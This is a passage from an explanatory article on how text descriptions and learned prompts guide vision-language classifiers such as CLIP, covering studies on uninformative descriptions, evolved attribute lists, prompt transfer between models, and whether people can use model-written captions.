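| Pets | 84.68% | 88.34% | 62% | 92.10% | 94.49% | 19% |
| Birds | 51.48% | 53.54% | 84% | 61.96% | 65.33% | 23% |
| Dogs | 59.59% | 61.49% | 49% | 76.76% | 78.89% | 21% |
| Aircraft | 21.36% | 22.89% | 58% | 48.21% | 50.56% | 5% |
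| Cars | 60.15% | 60.88% | 44% | 90.92% | 91.22% | 10% |

ChatGPT's judgements matched the researchers' about 86% of the time, but it looked for details without checking whether they were true. In one of the paper's examples of a visual description, a winter wren is "covered with brown and grey eyes". The share of text that would help a person is therefore probably smaller than the figure in the table.

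Early in training with SigLIP's scores, the language model described Chihuahuas as having a small body, large ears and wrinkled skin. By the end, it was writing about a pet named Huey who had died at eleven. When trained with CLIP's scores, it continued to describe the breed. When trained with scores from EVA, another of the seven models, it often wrote only the class name, sometimes several times in a row.

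### How much did the empty text contribute?

In 10 of the 33 successful combinations, under a quarter of the descriptions were informative, so the uninformative ones must have produced nearly all of the gain. For the other 23, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues classified the pictures twice, once with only the informative descriptions and once with only the uninformative ones. The uninformative descriptions alone improved considerably on the templates in 16 of these. In total, uninformative descriptions produced nearly all of the gain or contributed a good part of it in 26 of the 33 combinations.

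But the informative text alone also beat the templates in 19 of the 23 cases. It was more accurate than the uninformative text in 13 cases and less accurate in 10. Its advantage was clearest for CLIP on birds, where informative descriptions scored 52.88% and uninformative ones 46.50%.

The two groups were rarely the same size, which complicates all of these comparisons. For CLIP on birds, there were about 21 informative descriptions per species and four uninformative ones. Averaging over more texts can raise accuracy by itself, as the experiments with random words showed. In 18 of the 23 cases, the larger group was more accurate. The search may have produced more of whichever kind worked better, or the larger group may have been more accurate because it was larger. Repeating the comparison with equal numbers of descriptions would distinguish between these explanations.

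A small experiment with fixed templates avoids this problem. Adding "Click to enlarge" to "A photo of a…" raised SigLIP's accuracy on dogs from 77.23% to 78.24% and lowered CLIP's from 58.52% to 58.26%. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues suggest that SigLIP learned such phrases from text that software extracted from web images. The phrase is the same for every breed, so it can't describe any of them. The gain is small, but it is evidence that the search found a quirk of SigLIP.

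The strength of the plain-language penalty also matters. On flowers and birds, the researchers repeated the training with a weaker penalty, which let the language model move about twice as far from ordinary text. The informative share fell in 10 of 14 combinations. For MetaCLIP on birds it fell from 27% to 0.2%, as expected under Goodhart pressure, but for CLIP on birds it rose from 84% to 90%. Accuracy mostly rose a little, but CLIP's accuracy on flowers fell from 73.65% to 68.92%, losing almost half of the largest gain in the table above.

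### Are habitat words mistakes?

ChatGPT also checked whether each informative description mentioned appearance. "The bobolink is a North American bird," for example, does not. For CLIP on flowers, 64% of the informative descriptions did not mention appearance. Since 45% of all descriptions were uninformative, only about a fifth of the total described what the flower looks like.

Accuracy was also lowest with the visual descriptions, at 66.92%, compared with 72.19% for the uninformative ones and 73.54% for the non-visual ones. The visual group was again the smallest, with about five descriptions per class. Informative text helped by itself in 19 combinations, and non-visual descriptions were dominant or contributed considerably in 15 of them.

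Esfandiarpoor and colleagues consider this undesirable for many uses, though they don't claim that it always is. Habitat can be a good cue. A duck is usually on or near water, and a person who reads that a plant grows in deserts will look at the ground around it. The cue fails when the same plant is in a garden, but a person can see the garden in the photograph and give habitat less weight.

"North American" is less plausible as a visual cue, because a close-up of a bird doesn't show the continent. But an experienced birdwatcher could use the phrase to rule out species from elsewhere, and CLIP may have learned a similar association from captions. Other non-visual text may work as a second name for the class. One of CLIP's descriptions gives the grape hyacinth's Latin name, *Muscari*, and its flower descriptions often mention the plant's family. Since CLIP recognises classes much better by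 name than by description, this could explain why the non-visual texts did so well.

One could test whether CLIP was using the scenery by photographing the same plants against a plain background and adding the habitat words again. If the words still help, CLIP probably associates them with the species itself. Either way, most people couldn't sort photographs of birds by the phrase "a North American bird", so it is a poor description for a classifier that people are supposed to read and correct, though it may be a legitimate cue for raising accuracy.

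### Evolving attributes without the class name

The class name makes all these results harder to interpret. *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, 2024) removes it from both the search and the descriptions. Its program starts with a random list of attributes for each class. It then averages CLIP's scores over each list, as in Menon and Vondrick's method.

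The search then proceeds like evolution, with a language model supplying the mutations:

1. The program samples several earlier sets of lists, with a bias based on how well they classified the training pictures.
2. For one class at a time, it arranges the sampled lists from worst to best and asks Llama 2 to write another.
3. CLIP classifies the training pictures with the new list in place of an old one.
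4. The program stores the version with the lowest loss and repeats the process.

The language model receives neither the pictures nor the class name, so it can learn about the class only from the order of the lists. A preliminary phase separates each class from many unrelated ones, which gives the search some relevant attributes before it starts distinguishing closely related classes.

Chiquier and colleagues tested the method on five families of plants, fish and lichens, each with five or six species. They also used two sets of pictures that an image generator had made from invented words, which a language model can know nothing about. The averages over the five families are calculated from their results. Random guessing would give an average accuracy of about 19% on these families.

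| Method | Learns from labelled pictures? | Five families, average | Invented objects, set 1 | Invented objects, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | no | 27.9% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| Class name with GPT-3 descriptors | no | 29.6% | 28.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-3 descriptors only | no | 21.7% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| Words found by gradient search | yes | 24.7% | 16.7% | 55.6% |
| Evolved attributes, one earlier list shown | yes | 32.3% | 50.3% | 47.8% |
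| Evolved attributes, ten earlier lists shown | yes | 50.1% | 79.2% | 59.4% |

The paper stresses that the methods in the first three rows have the advantage of using the class names. But they learn nothing from the labelled pictures, so the fairest comparison is with gradient search, which adjusts word choices by following the slope of the loss. The score falls from 50.1% to 32.3% when Llama 2 is given only one earlier list, which suggests that it uses the pattern across lists. The individual scores are less certain because they appear to be fractions of 50 or 60 test pictures per family, which would give each a margin of error of 12 to 14 points.

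*LLMs as Visual Explainers* (2023) describes a similar search that does give the language model the class names, along with the classes that CLIP confuses and a record of which changes helped or hurt. Given the names, the model can recall real differences between species, but a reader can't tell which attributes came from the pictures and which from the language model's training.

The evidence that the evolved lists are readable is a set of examples. For lichens that are all orange or yellow, the attributes mostly describe structure and mention colour only where a species differs, as in "reddish tint". For the greenleaf manzanita, the search drops "green" because its relatives also have green leaves. Gradient search finds much less descriptive words. But nobody asked people to classify the pictures using the evolved lists, so although the attributes are in English, the study doesn't show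 that people would apply them as CLIP does.

In one example, the attributes for squirreltail, a grass from dry habitats, turned into the names of desert plants. Someone who took the list literally would look for those plants instead of a grass. Chiquier and colleagues present this as an advantage of readable attributes, since anyone can see from the list that the classifier has picked up a bias in the dataset. That is true here because the odd words are easy to spot, but plausible but wrong features of the grass would be much harder to catch.

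Lists also become less trustworthy when the classifier can weight every item. Gare and colleagues described each ImageNet picture by its similarity to 1,024 attributes and trained a linear classifier on those numbers, which scored 71.05%. Replacing the attributes with random strings still gave 65.37%, so most of that accuracy didn't depend on what the words meant. They also tried correcting a class by hand, for example by replacing "yellow" with "purple" for an unusually coloured lemon, but this brought only small gains.

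### Prompts that are no longer words

Prompt learning searches over vectors instead of words. The program replaces a phrase such as "a photo of a" with vectors and adjusts them in small steps until CLIP classifies the training pictures well. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any sentence. CoOp, the best-known method, does better than a search over words when there are enough training pictures. With sixteen per class, it scored 62.95% on ImageNet, while Gare and colleagues' selected attributes, added to the class names, scored 61.35%. With one per class, CoOp scored 57.15% and the attributes scored 60.13%. This fits the calculation about luck, since choosing from a fixed list of words leaves fewer ways to fit one picture by accident.

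Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, tried to translate such prompts back into words. They took CLIP's text vector for each class before and after CoOp's training and approximated it by a weighted sum of the vectors of 10,000 common caption words. The weights can't be negative, and a penalty sets most of them to zero. The words with the largest weights are a rough reading of the prompt.

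Across 11 datasets, an average of 1.6 of the original top ten words were still in the top ten after training, and another 6.8 had fallen below 100th place. For the satellite-image class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" left the top ten and "defend" and "baseman" entered it. CoOp had raised accuracy on that dataset by 60.3 points. Datasets whose words changed more tended to gain more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64, but this is based on only 11 datasets, and the satellite-image dataset is an extreme case.

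The new words may not be what the prompt "means" to CLIP. A faithful reconstruction took about 450 words, so the top ten are only a small part of it. Many of the 10,000 words have similar vectors, and a slight change in the prompt can replace one with another. Kamiya and colleagues say this instability may cause some of the turnover. They also studied only one version of CLIP and one training setup.

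"Baseman" also rose for "lined", a class of textures that has nothing to do with crops or baseball. The word may stand for some general effect of CoOp's training, or it may only approximate something that no word in the dictionary matches. Removing it from the sum and checking whether any labels changed would show whether the classifier depends on it, but Kamiya and colleagues didn't do this.

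## Giving one description to several interpreters

A search that uses only one model can produce a description that works only for that model. In a transfer test, a researcher checks for this by making a description with interpreter A, giving the same text to interpreter B, and measuring how well it still works.

### Gain and agreement

The simplest measure is the gain over a plain prompt w₀, such as "a photo of a pug". If a_B(w) is B's accuracy with the description w, then

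$$\text{gain}_B=a_B(w)-a_B(w_0),\qquad \text{share of errors removed}=\frac{a_B(w)-a_B(w_0)}{1-a_B(w_0)}$$

The share matters when A and B start from different accuracies, because an interpreter that is already right 90% of the time can't gain 20 points.

A description can improve accuracy for both A and B even if they respond to the text in unrelated ways. Suppose there are two possible labels, and A and B label the same 60 of 100 pictures correctly with the plain prompt. Adding the description corrects ten more for each. They then agree on all 100 pictures if the description corrected the same ten for both, but on only 80 if it corrected a different ten for each. Accuracy is 70% either way, so a transfer test should also compare the labels image by image, both with the description and with the plain prompt, since two interpreters may already agree on most pictures without the description.

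### Boosted sentences and gradient-made prompts

Jin, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, ran transfer tests on two kinds of text. Their own method, Text Prompt Boosting, selects from ready-made sentences. The pool for each class contains CLIP's 80 handwritten templates, sentences that language models wrote for earlier studies, and combinations of the two. As in Menon and Vondrick's method, the score for a class is CLIP's average over a list of texts. The program builds the lists from a few labelled pictures, each of which has a weight ω:

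1. It finds the one template that gives the lowest weighted error when every class uses it.
2. It goes through the classes in turn and adds to each list the sentence that most reduces the weighted error, until a full pass brings no improvement.
3. It raises the weights of the pictures that these lists get wrong and lowers the others.
4. It starts again with the new weights, usually for 50 rounds, and adds up the scores from all the rounds.

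The weighted error is

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i\neq y_i]$$

where ŷ_i is the predicted label of picture i and y_i the correct one. A picture that keeps going wrong gains weight until correcting it is worth more than correcting several easy ones. Reweighting of this kind is the core of AdaBoost, an established way of combining weak classifiers into a strong one.

The program may add the same sentence more than once, which gives it more influence on the average. Suppose nine texts for "beagle" average 0.280 on a picture of a beagle, and "basset hound" scores 0.285. Adding one copy of a sentence that scores 0.310 raises the beagle average to 0.283, still below "basset hound". Adding two copies raises it to about 0.2855, which changes the label to "beagle".

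In a demonstration with these two breeds, the first round describes beagles by their "large, floppy ears" and basset hounds by their "low stature". These descriptions lead to a wrong answer for a basset hound that is lying down with its ears and legs mostly out of view. The next round adds a sentence about how beagles enjoy company and play, which corrects that error but misclassifies a beagle. The round after that adds to both descriptions that the breed follows scents. These statements are true and in good English, but a person could hardly use them to sort photographs.

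The other kind of text comes from PEZ, a form of prompt learning that replaces the learned vectors with the nearest tokens in CLIP's vocabulary at each step. Jin and colleagues used it to find 16 tokens to put next to the class name. One prompt for "pug" begins "hey darby pls violets kissestc accept liza" and ends "life behaved pug", with hearts and a smiley in between. It also includes "adorable", which has some connection with pets, but the prompt doesn't describe a pug.

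They made both kinds of prompt with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, using sixteen labelled images per class, then gave them unchanged to the stronger ViT-L/14 version. The table shows average accuracy over eleven datasets. The shares are calculated from those averages.

| | Plain prompt | PEZ | Boosted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, accuracy | 55.98% | 61.09% | 70.32% |
| Gain | | +5.11 | +14.34 |
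| Share of errors removed | | 12% | 33% |
| ViT-L/14, accuracy | 71.07% | 53.02% | 78.46% |
| Gain | | −18.05 | +7.39 |
| Share of errors removed | | −62% | 26% |

The boosted sentences add 14.34 points with ResNet-50 and 7.39 with ViT-L/14. The difference is smaller as a share of each model's original errors, because ViT-L/14 makes far fewer. The sentences remove about 26% of its errors, compared with 33% for ResNet-50. This comparison is also imperfect, because the errors that remain with a stronger model may be harder to correct.

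Comparing two sets of prompts on the same model avoids the problem. When Jin and colleagues ran the boosting on ViT-L/14, its accuracy rose by 10.17 points to 81.24%. The sentences selected with ResNet-50 therefore gave ViT-L/14 about 73% of that gain.

PEZ failed because of the added tokens, not because the second interpreter was weak. ViT-L/14 is the better of the two models and scored 71% with a plain prompt. OpenAI trained both models on the same collection of pictures and captions, but the prompts still didn't transfer. Jin and colleagues conclude that such prompts behave like codes for one model.

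### What the boosted sentences carry over

Jin and colleagues also gave the ResNet-50 prompts to nine larger models that other groups had trained on other data. On all nine models, the boosted sentences raised accuracy by 3.7 to 6.4 points, cutting errors by 20% to 26%, while PEZ's prompts lowered accuracy by 12 to 28 points. The boosted sentences' result on ViT-L/14 was therefore not due only to OpenAI's training data.

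However, the texts still contain the class names, so the test measures only what the added words contribute. ViT-L/14 reaches 71% accuracy with the name alone. The test doesn't show that a second model could recognise a beagle from a description that leaves out "beagle", and CLIP does badly without names.

Part of the gain also has little to do with what the search learned from the pictures. In other tests, the researchers selected sentences with CLIP's ViT-B/32 and averaged the results over five larger models. Accuracy was 76.76% with the plain prompt, 79.66% with sentences selected using one labelled picture per class, and 82.07% with sixteen. More than half of the final gain was therefore already present with one picture per class. Some of the gain probably comes from averaging over many sentences, which helps CLIP regardless of their content. Testing the larger models with the same number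 of sentences chosen at random from the same pool would measure this effect.

The published accuracies also don't determine how often the models agree. If ResNet-50 labels 70.32% of pictures correctly and ViT-L/14 labels 78.46% correctly, they could give the same label to as few as 49% of pictures or as many as 92%. Only a comparison of individual labels could show whether the two models apply the sentences in the same way.

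Jin and colleagues suggest that prompts transfer better when they stay close to readable language. Their results fit this, but PEZ and boosting differ in more than readability. PEZ produces one string of 16 tokens, whereas boosting combines fifty rounds of lists, and a large average is less sensitive to one model's reaction to any single text. Unreadability alone also doesn't explain why PEZ's prompts fail to transfer, because Roth and colleagues' random words are just as unreadable and helped all three versions of CLIP. Unlike PEZ's prompts, those words hadn't been tuned to one model.

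Fitting descriptions more closely to the first model can also make them transfer less well to others. With sixteen pictures per class on ten datasets, Jin and colleagues compared fifty rounds of boosting with a single round that used many more altered copies of each picture. The single round scored higher on the model that selected the sentences (74.42% against 73.36%) but lower on four of the largest other models (83.12% against 84.49%). Anyone choosing by the first model's scores alone would therefore have picked the sentences that transferred less well.

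### Vectors that transfer better than words

If readable meaning made a prompt portable, translating an unreadable prompt into English should help it transfer. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (September 2026) tested something close to this on object detection, in which a model draws labelled boxes around the objects in a picture. The researchers used 20 datasets from specialised fields such as aerial photography and industrial inspection, with ten labelled pictures for training.

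The soft prompt trained for Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative multimodal model, consists of learned vectors rather than words. It takes up one to three token positions between the picture and the question. The vectors start out as the embedding of the blank-space token, which is usually still the nearest token after training, so looking up the nearest word doesn't show what the prompt does.

To put the soft prompt into words, the researchers had the model describe the objects in each training picture while the prompt was active, then condensed these descriptions into one instruction. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from the same family, either the soft prompt's original vectors or the written instruction. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when boxes have the right label and fit the object closely.

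| Prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Soft prompt | 14.7 | 10.7 or 11.6 |
| Verbal account of the soft prompt | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| Same describing procedure, no soft prompt | 12.2 | n/a |

The paper gives two averages for the transferred soft prompt without explaining the difference. In the dataset-by-dataset comparison, which has the higher average, the soft prompt did better than the text description on 18 of 20 datasets. The largest difference was on pictures of lacrosse, where the soft prompt scored 17.1 and the text description 7.1. Each result comes from a single training run, and the paper advises treating differences below about one point as ties. By that rule, the soft prompt does better on about twelve datasets and the text description on none.

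The verbal account didn't transfer to the newer model, where it scored slightly below the bare class names. The unreadable prompt it was made from did transfer, at least partly. Portability and readability are therefore separate properties, and a successful transfer between two models doesn't show that a person could understand the prompt.

But the test doesn't show that words in general carry less than vectors. On the original model, the describing procedure reached 12.2 without any soft prompt, and the soft prompt added only 0.3. The text was mostly a description of the objects that the model could have written without the soft prompt, and it contained very little of the information in the vectors. A better translation of the vectors into words might have transferred better.

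The vectors also had mixed results compared with class names alone, helping on 13 datasets by an average of 2.9 points and hurting on seven by an average of 3.1. The two models belong to the same family, and their internal representations may be similar enough for a vector from one to have some effect in the other. The researchers didn't try the same vectors on an unrelated model.

A side experiment with arithmetic illustrates why translation is hard. The researchers trained ten vectors to make a small model add or multiply numbers without written instructions. When they asked the model to explain the vectors alone, it produced fragments of unrelated scripts. At all 40 positions they checked, the nearest token was the same musical symbol. When they put two numbers after the vectors, as in training, and asked what the task was, the model often named the operation correctly. But it usually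 described the task of the single-digit addition vectors as completing a sequence, even though those vectors gave the right sum 96% of the time.

### Captions that a network understands and people don't

The most important second interpreter is a person, because the point of a text bottleneck is that people can read it. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) gave the same captions to CLIP and to people. In each task, the interpreter sees ten frames from one scene in a video and has to pick the one the caption describes, so guessing scores 10%.

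ClipCap, a neural captioner, wrote one caption for each target frame without seeing the other nine frames. People had written the other captions for an earlier dataset. They could see all ten frames and focused on what distinguished the target, such as a barely visible backpack. Over 1,872 tasks, CLIP picked the right frame 27.9% of the time with the neural captions and 17.4% with the human ones.

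The researchers then recruited 36 people online to do 1,044 of the tasks with each kind of caption.

| Who picked the frame | Human captions | Neural captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

CLIP scored 50.0% because Dessì and colleagues combined all 522 tasks it had solved with neural captions with 522 it had failed. Its ordinary success rate of 27.9% is fairer to compare with people's 12.8%, which was only slightly better than chance. The gap is still large.

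The same people were right more than half the time with human captions, so their failure had little to do with their ability to do the task. The neural captions are grammatical but vague and often wrong. One is "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it." They also change from frame to frame for no reason that a person would notice. When two targets came from the same scene and were at most one frame apart, ClipCap usually gave them different captions. Those differences seem to help CLIP. Even when the only alternatives were the two closest frames, it picked the right one 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

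Dessì and colleagues don't know how CLIP does this, but they point out that the captioner and the retriever both rely on CLIP's image encoder. The two may therefore make the same errors. If a shadow moves the encoder's vector for one frame slightly towards "dog", the captioner may mention a dog, and the retriever may then match "dog" to the same frame. The errors would cancel out for the retriever, but a person looking for a dog would find none. Testing the captions with a retriever that uses an unrelated image encoder would show whether this explanation is right.

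CLIP's 16.3% with human captions is harder to interpret. The captions were good enough for people, so the problem lies mainly with CLIP, which handles negation and words such as "left" badly, and the captions are full of both. In Andreas and colleagues' string-editing experiment, by contrast, the main problem was probably poor human text.

### Model labels and expert labels for the same concept

Picking one frame out of ten tests a whole caption. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) instead made a comparison one concept at a time, with concepts such as "necktie" in photographs of faces. They studied concept-bottleneck models, which predict an image's label from its scores for named concepts. Experts traditionally label the training pictures for each concept, but this is expensive, so newer designs get the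 labels from a vision-language model.

Debole and colleagues tested three such designs on three datasets with expert labels. They gave every design the experts' list of concepts, so differences in labels couldn't come from differences in wording. One design uses CLIP's similarity scores directly, so testing it compares CLIP with the experts. The other two train another network on labels or scores from an existing model, so a poor result may also reflect errors in that training.

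The models' labels could differ considerably from the experts', depending on the task. The classifiers often predicted the right final label from poor concepts, and final accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality. The digit experiments on reasoning shortcuts had a similar result, although the concepts there had no written description.

To compare a similarity score with a yes/no label, they used the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random picture without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It works for rare concepts, where accuracy is misleading. If 5% of face pictures include a necktie, a model that never detects one is still right 95% of the time. But like the scores on Winoground, the area under the curve depends only on ranking, so even a score of 1 doesn't guarantee agreement on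 yes/no labels.

Debole and colleagues also measured leakage, the extra information in concept scores that caption bottlenecks are meant to keep out. If expert labels for "young" are nearly useless for predicting whether a face is a man's but the model's scores for "young" predict it well, those scores must contain something else. The researchers rank the k concepts from least to most related to the final label. They then train one simple classifier on the experts' labels for the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. The measure averages the model's advantage over all values of ℓ:

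$$\text{leakage}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(F_{\text{model}}(\ell)-F_{\text{expert}}(\ell),\,0\big)$$

F is the F1 score on the final label, and Z is the average room for improvement over the expert labels, so leakage can be at most 1. With three concepts, the expert labels might give scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model's labels 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The model's average advantage is then about 0.18 and the average room for improvement is about 0.33. Dividing the first by the second gives a leakage of 0.55.

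An interpreter can therefore match the experts quite well on a concept and still have high leakage. Expert labels can also be wrong or inconsistent, so the standard for a model's labels is how often two experts agree.

### Choosing a second interpreter

If a description works with one interpreter but fails with another, it may depend on a quirk of the first, or the second may be too weak to apply a good description. Success with both can mean that they apply the words properly or that they make the same mistake. How much either result reveals depends on which interpreters are compared.

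Suppose half of the descriptions a search finds work because of their meaning and half because of a quirk. The first two columns of figures below are invented rates at which each kind works for a second interpreter. The last two give the resulting probability that a description works because of its meaning.

| Second interpreter | Meaningful text works | Quirk works | Meaningful, if transfer succeeds | Meaningful, if it fails |
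|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, close relative of the first | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Capable, unrelated | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Weak, unrelated | 20% | 10% | 67% | 47% |

If a description also works with a closely related model, that success barely changes the initial 50%. CLIP's match between "a large, stocky cat" and stock photographs of jaguars could easily recur in another version of CLIP trained on the same captions. Failure is more informative, because a capable related model should be able to use a meaningful description. PEZ's collapse on ViT-L/14 is therefore strong evidence that its prompts are a code, while the boosted sentences' success on that model is weaker evidence that they are meaningful.

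Models from different developers are a better choice, though many of them learned from similar web pages and may have picked up the same associations. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that different models favour different attributes, and that the phrase "Click to enlarge" helped SigLIP but not CLIP classify dog breeds. A transfer test would detect that phrase, but not one that has the same effect on every model trained on web captions.

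A generative multimodal model differs more from CLIP in how it handles language. But some of these models, including LLaVA-1.5, take their picture vectors from a CLIP encoder, and this kind of overlap may explain Dessì and colleagues' results. Generative models may also infer the class from the description and ignore its details. A program executor with separately trained detectors avoids both problems, but only for descriptions within its vocabulary. It interprets other descriptions poorly, so its failures on them reveal little.

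It helps to first test the second interpreter on descriptions that people are known to apply successfully. Dessì and colleagues had this control for their participants, who did well with human captions. CLIP would have failed the same test, so we can infer almost nothing about a new human caption from CLIP's failure on it.

People are the most informative second interpreters of ordinary words. If a person and CLIP both take a desert background as a sign of a cactus, that association doesn't mislead people who read the description, because they make it too. For specialist terms about plants, the second interpreter should be a botanist, because someone who has never heard of a "lanceolate" leaf will fail even with a correct description.
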